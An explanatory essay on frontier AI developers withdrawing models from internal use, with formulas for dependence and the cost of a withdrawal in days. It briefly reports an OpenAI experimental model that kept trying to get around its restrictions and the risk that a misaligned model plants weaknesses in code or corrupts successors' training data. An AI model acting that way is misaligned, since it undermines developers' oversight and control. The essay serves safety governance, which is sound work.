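# Withdrawing an AI model that its own developer depends on

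## What it means to withdraw a model from internal use

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They sell access to their models, and their own staff also use them to write software, run experiments, produce training data and do office work. If a model turns out to be unsafe, the company may have to withdraw it from the people and systems that use it, which slows the company's own research.

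Researchers call a company's use of its own model internal deployment, but they define the term differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, limits it to systems available exclusively to the company that built them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) drops the word "exclusively", because it would leave out models that do sensitive work inside the company and are also on sale. The wider definition suits the question of withdrawal better, because an engineer who loses a model loses the same help whether or not customers also have it. Here, internal deployment means any use of a model inside the company that developed it, whether or not the model is public, and withdrawal means ending or suspending that use for all purposes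 or for some.

### Who uses the model, and for what

Stix and colleagues split internal use into access and application. Privileged access means that people inside the company are able and permitted to use a system before outsiders can. It may extend to the whole company (sometimes including contractors), to selected teams, or to a few leaders. AI systems can be users too. An agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a code runner or a browser) may call another model, and so may an automatic reviewer that checks each piece of submitted code. Anyone who withdraws a model has to find these automatic users as well as the people.

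Insiders may also get versions that the public never sees. Some researchers work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Staff may be able to write the system prompt, the standing instruction that shapes a model's behaviour, or train variants that are hard to keep track of. Models used internally can also be given permission to read the company's code and documents, write new code, and run it on the company's machines. Wider permissions make a model more useful but also make its mistakes more dangerous, so a fault may be most worrying in the jobs where the model helps most.

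Privileged application is what users do with their access, and Stix and colleagues grade it by how much they hand over:

- In light professional use, a researcher asks a question or gets help with a draft.
- In work support, the model does a portion of a job and a person or another system acts on the result.
- As a virtual worker, the model takes its own decisions on a whole project, and in the extreme case replaces a team.

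The effect of withdrawing a model probably depends on how the developer uses it. Staff who lose a drafting aid would draft more slowly, while a project that relied on a virtual worker may have nobody left to work on it.

Apollo Research acknowledged in its primer that much of this was conjecture, because developers had disclosed very little. Charnock and colleagues had more disclosures to draw on. OpenAI has disclosed that its research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, and Anthropic has disclosed that staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of that model's development. The list of privileged tasks that Charnock and colleagues give covers AI research, engineering, generating training data, evaluations, safety research and maintaining core computing systems. It excludes office work, but a company that loses its model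 loses that help too. Some models check other models' output for signs of trouble, and withdrawing one of these removes a safety check unless something replaces it.

The primer's best-known claim is that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them. The weak form of this claim is nearly self-evident, since a company has a model before it can sell it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The strong form is that companies will keep their best systems to themselves, perhaps for the systems' entire working life, to automate their own researchers' work and deny rivals the benefit. Events in 2026 don't settle whether the strong form is true. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June but released updated versions of its top models in November.

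Even in the weak form, the developer is the only user for some months, and its work may come to depend on a model that no outsider has examined. Internal deployment also affects later releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as "upstream" of external deployment, because a company's choices about its own use of models shape which products exist later and when.

### Three acts that go by the name of a pause

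Newspapers use "pause" for at least three things. A developer can stop a training run, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. It can recall a public product, so that customers lose access. Or it can withdraw a model from internal use.

Anthropic's announcements of 30 November 2026 show how easily these can be confused. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back the full internal deployment of one of them. None of these is a recall or a withdrawal in the strict sense. Customers lost nothing they already had, and holding a model back from staff is less disruptive than taking away one they already rely on. OpenAI also paused training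 that year and, within about a week, held back a public release, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The only one of these decisions that took a model away from internal users was a separate case at OpenAI, reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, in which the company paused internal deployment of an experimental model that kept trying to get around its restrictions.

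Stopping training doesn't withdraw a model from internal use. Training produces a file of weights, which servers load and run when people use the model, a process called inference. Halting a training run prevents further changes to the weights in that run, but it doesn't affect existing files or the servers that run them, so coding agents already at work keep working. The interrupted run will usually have left intermediate copies that staff can also load and use. Smaller-scale internal research continues during Anthropic's training delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Existing models can keep helping with research for the next model, even though that model will arrive later.

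Withholding a model from the public also leaves its developer free to keep using it internally, and some people want that. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* considers a strategy of keeping a wide gap between internal and public models so that defenders against misuse stay ahead of attackers. Defenders have that advantage only if someone with access keeps using the better model.

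Withdrawing a model and stopping training are separate acts, but they affect one another. If engineers rely on the model to debug training runs, withdrawing it will slow training.

### Degrees of withdrawal

A developer can usually withdraw a model in part instead of altogether. It can remove the model from individual sessions, restrict what the model may do, or withdraw it from particular kinds of work or users. In the table, a workload is one defined job on the developer's computers, such as an evaluation, a training run or a set of coding agents.

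| What the developer withdraws | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| One session | A single run, for example an agent that has strayed from its task | All other sessions |
| Tool use | Running code, browsing, changing files | Text answers that a person reads and acts on |
| A class of workloads | One kind of job, such as research into more capable models | Other kinds of job |
| A group of users | Access for some teams, contractors or automatic callers | Access for everyone else |
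| The whole model | All internal use, including variants trained from it | Work moved to another model or to people |

The rows run roughly from narrow to broad, but not strictly from least to most disruptive. Cutting off tool use across a company that runs thousands of coding agents could disrupt far more work than cutting off one team. Developers can also combine rows or move back to a narrower one. After its pause, for example, OpenAI resumed internal deployment of the experimental model only on a limited basis.

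Anthropic's 14-day rule is a current example of restricting a model by class of work. After training a model that advances capability, the company waits two weeks before using it to make future models more capable. Business Today reports that safety and security work can start as soon as the company has approved the model for internal use. The rule only delays use, but a withdrawal by class of work would have to make the same distinction, which is hard to draw. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. I think the objection is partly fair, because a better method for debugging training code helps both safety and capability work. Somebody would have to judge what each job is for, which isn't necessary when software blocks a tool for everyone.

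Withdrawing the whole model also means finding the variants that staff have trained from it, since these may carry the same fault. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could put exploitable weaknesses into code or corrupt the training data of its successors. Ending its use prevents new damage of that kind, but the developer would still have to check the old code and data.

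### Dependence, and what it is measured against

When a developer withdraws a model, the work usually passes to a fallback model, most often an older one. The developer's dependence on a model is the output it would lose by replacing that model with the best permitted alternative. A company may therefore do most of its work with AI but depend little on its newest model, if the previous model is nearly as good.

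A speed factor makes this concrete. Set the pace of a developer's research and engineering at 1 when its staff, at full skill, work with no AI. Let *s* be the pace with the current model and *f* the pace with the fallback. Dependence, as a share of current output, is then

(*s* − *f*) / *s*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer works at 2 times its pace without AI when it uses the current model, and at 1.6 times when it uses the fallback. Withdrawing the current model would then reduce output by a fifth. Comparing the current model with no AI at all would give a loss of half, which overstates the effect of withdrawing this one model.

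The reason for a withdrawal can also affect the size of the loss, because it can limit which older models are still permitted. Models from one family may share training methods and data, so a fault that disqualifies the newest may also disqualify the one before it. If the best model still permitted gives a pace of only 1.2, the loss doubles to two fifths.

### The argument in outline

The worry about dependence comes down to four steps:

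1. The model speeds up the developer's work.
2. The developer's plans come to assume that speed.
3. Withdrawing the model therefore delays the plans.
4. The people who must decide on withdrawal are the people who bear the delay.

If all four steps hold, there is reason to expect developers to withdraw models later, more narrowly or for a shorter time than they would if delay did them no harm. The first two steps are empirical. If the fallback is slower and the plans have no slack, they imply the direction of the effect in the third step, but its size is also empirical. The fourth depends on who holds the authority and what they stand to lose.

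The claim that models speed up the work has the most support, but the evidence is limited. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the change. But that estimate measures how fast the models improve, not how fast their developers work, and it doesn't isolate any single model's contribution. Earlier evidence was weaker. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff to judge that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily do the jobs of entry-level researchers.

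Outsiders have little evidence about whether a developer's plans assume the speed the model adds, because schedules are internal documents. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run that the company later moved to January. A proper test would compare deadlines, hiring and computing budgets set before a model arrived with those set after it. If managers keep the extra speed as slack, withdrawing the model uses up that slack and the deadlines don't have to change.

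Losing a coding model may delay a project a lot if researchers are waiting for someone to write the code, but barely at all if they are waiting for computers to become free. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of "costly delays" from holding models back. He also called the six-week training delay substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both remarks concern models that came late, so they are indirect evidence about the effect of losing one already in use.

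At present, the developer mostly decides whether to withdraw a model from internal use. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that control over a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". His legislative proposals would give regulators the final say by letting them block internal deployment as well as commercial release where they judged the risk unacceptable (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It is less clear what a developer loses by a delay. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" (quoted in Tech Trenches). Its shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day it announced the training delay, but this is poor evidence that the delay did no harm, since index funds had to buy the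 stock that day.

Developers have also restricted internal use despite the drawbacks, as OpenAI did with its experimental model, so withdrawal is possible even when a developer depends on a model. If the argument is right, dependence should still affect when developers withdraw a model and how much of its use they restrict. One way to test this is to compare the date staff first had good reason to worry about a model with the date they lost access to it, and check whether the gap grows as the model does more of the company's work.

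## Measuring how much a developer depends on a model

Developers publish a good deal about how much their staff use AI, but very little about how much work they would lose by withdrawing a particular model. Usage figures don't measure that dependence, because they don't show how well the fallback model would do the same work. People easily misread them as a measure of it because they are high and have risen fast.

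### What the usage figures count

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed how people inside and outside the company used Codex up to 11 June 2026. Codex started as a coding tool in April 2025, but OpenAI's staff now also use it for planning, recruiting and sales. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, 97.9 percent of employees use it, up from about 40 percent in August 2025. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that all the numbers come from the company that sells the product. The same is true of nearly every usage figure from other developers.

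The figures for departments are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the average engineer at OpenAI generates 99 percent of their output tokens with Codex, and the average lawyer or recruiter generates more than 85 percent. These percentages count only what people generate with Codex and ChatGPT, so they don't measure how much of their work people do with Codex. For example, a lawyer who drafts nine contracts by hand and the tenth with Codex would score 100 percent.

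The figures also cover Codex as a product rather than any one model, and OpenAI has moved Codex to stronger models over time. If the company withdrew the newest model, staff could keep using Codex with an older one, and the 97.9 percent figure might hardly change.

OpenAI also reports that the median researcher's use was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. The increase was 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. These figures again count tokens, so they measure growth in text, not in research results. An agent that reads files, runs tests and tries again writes far more than a chatbot that answers a question, and Johnston and colleagues attribute part of the growth to people switching from chatbots to agents.

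Use is also very uneven. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours, while people at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in a day by running several agents at once. A survey of typical staff would miss the people whom losing the model would probably affect most.

Anthropic measures both the use of its model, Claude, and the share of the company's code that Claude writes. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's leaders have also cited 90 percent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the 90 percent claim. Comparing companies is harder still. Fortune (2026) compared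 70 to 90 percent at Anthropic with about 30 percent at Microsoft, but the Microsoft figure was nine months older, and the two companies may not have counted the same things.

In September 2026 Anthropic added the R&D Automation Index, which measures who leads the work. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and had reached AL5 in none of it. Anthropic worked out these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledged the risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI's work, according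 to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The rise in the index is indirect evidence of how falling back to an older model would affect the work. If the best permitted substitute dated from February, staff might have to go back to closely directing much of the work that Claude now leads. But some of the rise may have come from staff learning to delegate, a habit they would keep with an older model. The index can't separate this learning from improvements in the model.

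Counts of agents and their hours can also overstate how much work agents do, because they may include time spent waiting for people. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* cited a later company report that agents work six hours for every hour employees work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reported that agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If the six hours include this waiting, agents do about 1.2 hours of active work for each human hour.

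### Why heavy use can mean little dependence

The formula for dependence, (*s* − *f*) / *s*, compares the pace of work with the current model (*s*) to the pace with the fallback (*f*), and doesn't include usage. Suppose staff at two companies write 90 percent of their code with the newest model and work at twice their pace without AI. At the first company, staff using the previous model would work at 1.9 times their pace without AI, so withdrawing the newest model would reduce output by 5 percent. At the second, they would work at only 1.2 times that pace, so output would fall by 40 percent.

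A developer can also depend on a model it uses little, if the model does a job that nothing else covers. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on old code, it found that reviewing every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. A reviewer like this might account for a small share of a company's tokens, but withdrawing it would let more bugs through.

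Bottlenecks can also keep a company's output from rising as much as each employee's. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as with no AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Taken literally, going back to Mythos 5 would halve each person's output. The company's output would fall by less if part of its work doesn't get faster with AI.

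Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much less. If a share *p* of the work goes *k* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the overall pace is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

Suppose that AI speeds up half of the work, making that half 12 times faster with the new model and 6 times faster with the fallback. Overall, work would then proceed at 1.85 times its pace without AI under the new model and 1.71 times under the fallback, so switching to the fallback would reduce total output by only about 7 percent. If AI speeds up nine tenths of the work, the same switch would reduce output by 30 percent. Dependence can therefore rise steeply as AI takes over the remaining steps, even if the gap between the two models stays the same.

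The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that nobody reorganises the work, which isn't quite realistic. But Anthropic has met this kind of bottleneck, as its staff now produce so much code that human review slows them down.

### What productivity studies show

A randomised trial is normally a good way to measure how much a tool helps. METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. With the models of early 2025, AI slowed them down. A follow-up with newer models suggested a real speedup, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the method as no longer reliable.

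Some developers didn't want to work without AI, so they declined to take part in METR's trial or left out tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Suppose AI would halve the time for two of a developer's ten tasks and make no difference to the other eight. If she leaves out those two, the trial finds no gain. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested. Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the time they spent on one task no longer measured how much they got done.

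This bias is a problem for measuring dependence because the missing tasks are the ones where losing the model would probably do the most harm. The refusals suggest that people rely on AI, but they don't show how much. Developers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. Anthropic cites METR's research on this as a reason to think that its own staff overestimate their gains.

Another problem is deciding what to count. Johnston and colleagues summarise *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) as finding large gains on individual tasks that carry over only imperfectly to final output, because later steps still need people. In an invented example, AI tools raise a company's coding activity by 150 percent but its releases by only 25 percent. If removing the tools exactly reversed those gains, activity would fall by 60 percent and releases by 20 percent, so a company that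 measured its dependence by counting code changes would overestimate the loss in releases by a factor of three.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring this dependence for a whole frontier developer. It estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the multiple could be between 1.3 and 3, and that METR credited AI with around 80 percent of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It also called the staff polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains aren't the same as company-wide gains.

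This is not a speed factor in the sense used here, because Anthropic's staff already had AI help during the earlier period, but it allows a rough calculation. If the company moves at 2 times its earlier pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, returning to the AI tools of that period would slow it to about 1.2 times the earlier pace, a loss of 40 percent. If AI's share is also 80 percent at the ends of METR's range, the loss would be about 18 percent at the low end and 53 percent at the high end. A fallback model from mid-2026 would be better than those earlier tools, so withdrawing only the newest model should reduce the pace by less, not counting the disruption of switching.

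The estimate also rose quickly during the autumn. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card (technical report) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, and METR's central figure from benchmark scores was 1.9. METR's figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card because it included models that Anthropic had not released. An internal withdrawal may well involve those models, and outsiders who test only public models can't see their effect.

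Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

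### Comparing a model with its fallback

None of these studies compares the newest model with the one that would replace it. Staff polls come closest, if a company asks the same question about successive models. The ratio of the results may then matter more than the absolute numbers. If people exaggerate by the same factor each time, and the true speed factors are 6 and 3 instead of 12 and 6, the loss is still half. But if they exaggerate the gain over working without AI, and the true gains are a tenth of the reported ones, the speed factors are 2.1 and 1.5 and the loss is 29 percent. Even the ratio of two polls is therefore weak evidence, especially if staff have moved to different work in the meantime.

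Tests on fixed tasks avoid some of this. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise, which is to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Opus 4 would be a poor substitute for Mythos Preview on this task, although Anthropic warns against reading the multiples as real gains in training speed.

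The gap looks smaller on research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked several models what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. A researcher who wants a second opinion might lose little by going back to Opus 4.5. The two tests used different pairs of models, so they don't give a clean comparison between jobs, but a single figure for the whole company would probably hide large differences from one job to another.

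A developer can also estimate its dependence from records of real work. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. If a fallback model from six months earlier succeeded at only the old rate of 26 percent, about two thirds of the sessions that now succeed would fail. The share of work lost could be smaller, since engineers could correct the model or finish the job themselves. The tasks may also have changed over the six months, and Claude again judged whether the sessions succeeded.

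A developer can settle some of these doubts by experiment, because it controls which model its staff use. In a simple test, it would rerun about a hundred finished tasks on the fallback from the same starting files and have reviewers grade both results without knowing which model produced them. This wouldn't measure how people adapt to the fallback. In a fuller trial, the developer would move half the teams to the fallback for a month, then swap the halves and compare what the teams finished with each model.

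This trial would be easier on participants than METR's were, since everyone keeps an AI model and nobody chooses which tasks to submit. Staff could still save difficult jobs for the month when they have the better model, so the company would also need to count postponed work. The trial would reduce output moderately. If work turned out to be 10 percent slower with the fallback, the company would lose 5 percent of its output for two months.

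### A dependence inventory

A company-wide percentage doesn't tell the person in charge of a withdrawal what will stop working. For that they need an inventory, which is a list of the workloads that use the model with an estimate of the loss for each. A developer could build one as follows:

1. List the workloads from the records of calls to the model. Asking team leaders isn't enough, because they may not know about every automatic caller.
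2. Record the exact version of the model and the tools it can use. "Codex" or "Claude" is too vague, since either name covers several models.
3. Name the substitute, which may be an older model, people or nothing. Add a second choice in case the fault extends to the first.
4. Measure the time to switch by trying it.
5. Estimate the output lost once the switch is complete, in units of finished work.
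6. Note who is affected, including the people who wait for the results.

Switching to another model can take longer when staff have built more around the current one. In one week of June 2026, 96.2 percent of active Codex users at OpenAI used at least one "skill", a set of instructions for a recurring job. An older model may be able to run the same skills, but if it is weaker, it might need more detailed instructions.

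Some workloads have no obvious substitute, because people would never have done the work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Losing a model that does such work leaves the errors in place but may not delay other work. The inventory should mark these jobs separately so that they don't inflate the estimate of what the company needs to replace.

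The table gives two invented entries, one for coding and one for evaluation.

| | Coding | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Agents write changes to the training software | A model grades 10,000 answers in each safety test |
| Model | Newest model, with permission to run code | Newest model, text only |
| Substitute | Previous model | Previous model, with people checking 1,500 answers |
| Time to switch | 2 working days | 3 working days |
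| Output lost | 5 of 50 merged changes a week | 50 staff hours per test |
| Who is affected | 40 engineers and the team that runs training | Evaluation staff and everyone waiting for the result |

In the coding entry, the agents and engineers produce 60 usable changes a week with the newest model and 45 with the previous one. Reviewers can only get through 50 a week, so 10 of the 60 were piling up unread. Switching to the previous model therefore cuts the number that reach the codebase by 10 percent, from 50 to 45, even though the number produced falls by a quarter. If the team merges nothing during the two days of switching, it also has a one-time loss of 20 changes, as many as it would lose in four weeks of working with the previous model. For a short withdrawal, the time to switch may therefore matter more than the quality of the fallback.

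In the evaluation entry, the older model grades just as many answers but less accurately, so a count of finished grades would show no loss. The team tests both models on 500 answers that people have already graded. The newest model disagrees with the human grades 5 percent of the time, and the older model 10 percent. In a full test, that means about 1,000 wrong grades instead of 500. Suppose people can bring the errors back down to 500 by checking the 1,500 answers that are hardest for the older model to grade. At 30 answers an hour, this takes 50 hours of work, or about a day and a half for four people.

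The reason for the withdrawal can change this second entry a good deal. If the company no longer trusts the newest model's judgement, it may also have to redo grades the model has already given, and it may want extra tests at the same time to find out what is wrong with the model. The entry should therefore include the number of past results that depend on the model, as well as the number the model produces each week.

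People can replace a model only where the volume is small enough and they still have the skill to do the work. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further automated review, and only about 50 reach a person. If a person could check 30 an hour, a rate assumed here for illustration, checking all 100,000 would take more than 80 full-time reviewers. A second model is probably the only realistic substitute for that workload.

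Adding up the losses in an inventory can give the wrong total because delays can overlap. If the training team is waiting for both software changes and test results, a delay in one may add nothing to a delay in the other. It is more useful to identify the workloads that hold up the next training run or release, and to measure those most carefully.

An inventory also goes out of date quickly, so a developer would need to repeat the measurements whenever a new model arrives or staff hand over a new kind of work. At Anthropic, Claude led almost none of the research in February 2026 and about a quarter of it by August.

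## Estimating what a withdrawal costs

An inventory shows which jobs a withdrawal would slow, but whoever decides whether to withdraw the model also needs an estimate of the total delay. Days of lost progress are a convenient unit because developers plan by date and can compare the delay with a rival's lead.

### The formula

The speed factor is s_new with the model and s_alt with whatever remains after the withdrawal, which may be a fallback model or staff with no AI.

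Over *D* days with the model, the developer would do s_new × *D* units of work, where one unit is a day's work by fully skilled staff without AI. After the withdrawal it does s_alt × *D* units. Dividing the difference by s_new, the amount of work in one day at the current pace, gives the loss in days:

days lost = *D* × (1 − s_alt / s_new).

This is the dependence formula multiplied by the length of the withdrawal. If the pace returns to s_new afterwards and the plan has no slack, everything finishes that many days late. The result is at most *D*, the loss when all work stops.

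The table applies it to two invented companies. AI makes one of them 1.5 times as fast as its staff alone, and the other 5 times as fast.

| Pace with the model | What remains | Pace with what remains | Days lost in an 11-day withdrawal | Days lost in an 18-day withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Fallback model | 1.35 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | Staff at full skill, no AI | 1 | 3.7 | 6 |
| 1.5 | Staff out of practice, no AI | 0.8 | 5.1 | 8.4 |
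| 5 | Fallback model | 3 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| 5 | Staff at full skill, no AI | 1 | 8.8 | 14.4 |

In the first row, the fallback works at 90% of the current pace (1.35 / 1.5), so the company loses 10% of 18 days, or 1.8 days.

The heavily automated company loses more with its fallback than the other company loses with no AI, provided the other company's staff are at full skill, because the heavily automated company's fallback is much slower than its current model. With a fallback at 4.5, it would lose 1.8 days, the same as the other company, which gets far less from AI. The gap between the current model and the fallback therefore matters more than total use when a company has a fallback it is allowed to use. If it has none, total use determines the loss, and the heavily automated company loses 14.4 days.

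METR's estimate for Anthropic gives a rough idea of the real scale. It implied a loss of about 40 percent from going back to the AI tools of 2024 and 2025. Over 18 days, that would be a loss of about 7 days, or 3 to 10 days across METR's range. Losing only the newest model should have a smaller effect.

### What the formula assumes

Averaging the loss across the company assumes that a team working at nine tenths of its usual pace makes nine tenths of the progress, which isn't true of some research. If a training run needs the withdrawn model to grade answers and no other model can do it, the run stops. If the next release depends on that run, the release may slip by 18 days even though the average loss across the company is 1.8 days.

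Other work is easier to separate. When OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in 2026, smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company also stopped its frontier models from running code in its research clusters and reviewed workloads one by one before letting them resume.

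If workloads return on different dates, a developer can apply the formula to each one and weight the results by each workload's share of output. For example, the company at 1.5, with no fallback, might restore 60 percent of its work after 3 days, another 30 percent after 11 days and the last 10 percent after 18 days. Each workload loses a third of its output until its AI returns, so the company loses (0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 11 + 0.1 × 18) / 3, or 2.3 days of output. Applying the 18-day wait to all its work would give 6 days. The lower figure holds only if the workloads already restored don't have to wait for the others.

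The announced end of a pause can also be a poor guide to *D*. After OpenAI's two-week pause ended, its head of safety, Mia Glaese, said things were still very far from normal, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*.

The formula also assumes that switching is instant. If nothing gets done for the first *S* days, the loss becomes

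*D* × (1 − s_alt / s_new) + *S* × (s_alt / s_new).

If switching takes two days, the company whose fallback works at 1.35 loses 3.6 days instead of 1.8. If it had only unaided staff, working at 1, the same two days would raise its loss from 6 days to 7.3. Slow switching therefore adds more to the loss when the fallback is good, because the company would have done more work on the idle days.

Both versions treat s_alt as constant. In practice, people may get better at using the fallback over 18 days, or they may do the jobs it handles well first and be left with the ones it can't do.

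### Costs outside the formula

Retesting takes staff time at the start and end of a withdrawal. Before the fallback takes over, engineers have to check that it works with the existing instructions and tools. Before the withdrawn model returns, they have to confirm that its fault is gone. The time needed to recheck the model's old code and data depends on how long the model was in use before the withdrawal, so a one-day withdrawal can require as much rechecking as an 18-day one.

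Withdrawing a model interrupts the agents that are using it. For example, if 1,000 agents are on average four hours into their tasks and half of their work so far is unusable, the developer immediately loses 2,000 hours of agent work. Saving files often reduces this loss, because the fallback model can continue from the saved version. Experiments are harder to rescue, because grades from two different models may not be comparable. If the model is replaced halfway through grading, the team may have to grade everything again.

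Some losses continue after the model is back, because the developer may restore it with tighter permissions or closer monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the compute used for monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. If new controls slowed a company's work by 2 percent, it would lose 1.8 days of work over the next 90 days, as much as in the whole withdrawal in the table's first row. Counting all of these losses against the withdrawal would be unfair, because a careful developer might have needed the same controls anyway.

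A withdrawal also saves some money. Willison (2026) described an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from nearly nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, 18 days without AI would save almost $11,000 per researcher, and the developer could use the chips this frees for experiments. Willison guessed that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he was right, most of the spending went on the newest model, and the developer would still save part of the money if staff switched to a cheaper one.

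A developer can estimate the cost of lost progress from its research budget. A developer with a hypothetical budget of $10 billion a year spends about $27 million a day, mostly on salaries and computers that it has to pay for even if the work slows down. Losing 1.8 days of progress would waste about $49 million, and losing 14.4 days would waste about $395 million.

If the delay pushes back a model's release, it also postpones revenue. A new model that would bring in an extra $20 million a day will have brought in $120 million less by any given date if it arrives six days late. The developer gets most of this back if the model's successor is also six days late, because the model then sells for just as long, but loses those six days of sales if the successor arrives on time. Customers who sign with a rival in the meantime may not come back.

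A release may slip by more or fewer days than the formula gives. A team with slack in its schedule may absorb the delay completely, while one that misses its slot on a shared computing cluster may have to wait weeks for another.

### Position against rivals

Epoch AI publishes an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between then and June 2026, 17 later models took the top place, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

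Most work continues at a slower pace during a withdrawal, so the usual loss is smaller than if all work stopped. In the table, an 18-day withdrawal loses the developer 1.8 to 14.4 days, which is 4 to 29 percent of seven weeks. An 11-day withdrawal loses it 2 to 18 percent. If all work stopped, the losses would be 37 percent for 18 days and 22 percent for 11. A developer with a good fallback would probably lose very little of its lead, while a heavily automated one with no fallback could lose more than a quarter of it.

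Seven weeks is the median time a single model holds the record, and a developer can stay ahead for longer by beating its own record. Globaia, which runs a dashboard based on Epoch's data, counted only 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one developer to another. The index covers public releases, so it doesn't show which company has the best internal model.

The loss looks small when measured in points. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 18 days of progress amount to 0.7 points and 11 days to 0.4. The uncertainty range for a single model is much wider, and for GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June, it ran from 158 to 170. Customers would hardly notice a 0.7-point difference, but it could decide which company ranks first, because Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change at the top.

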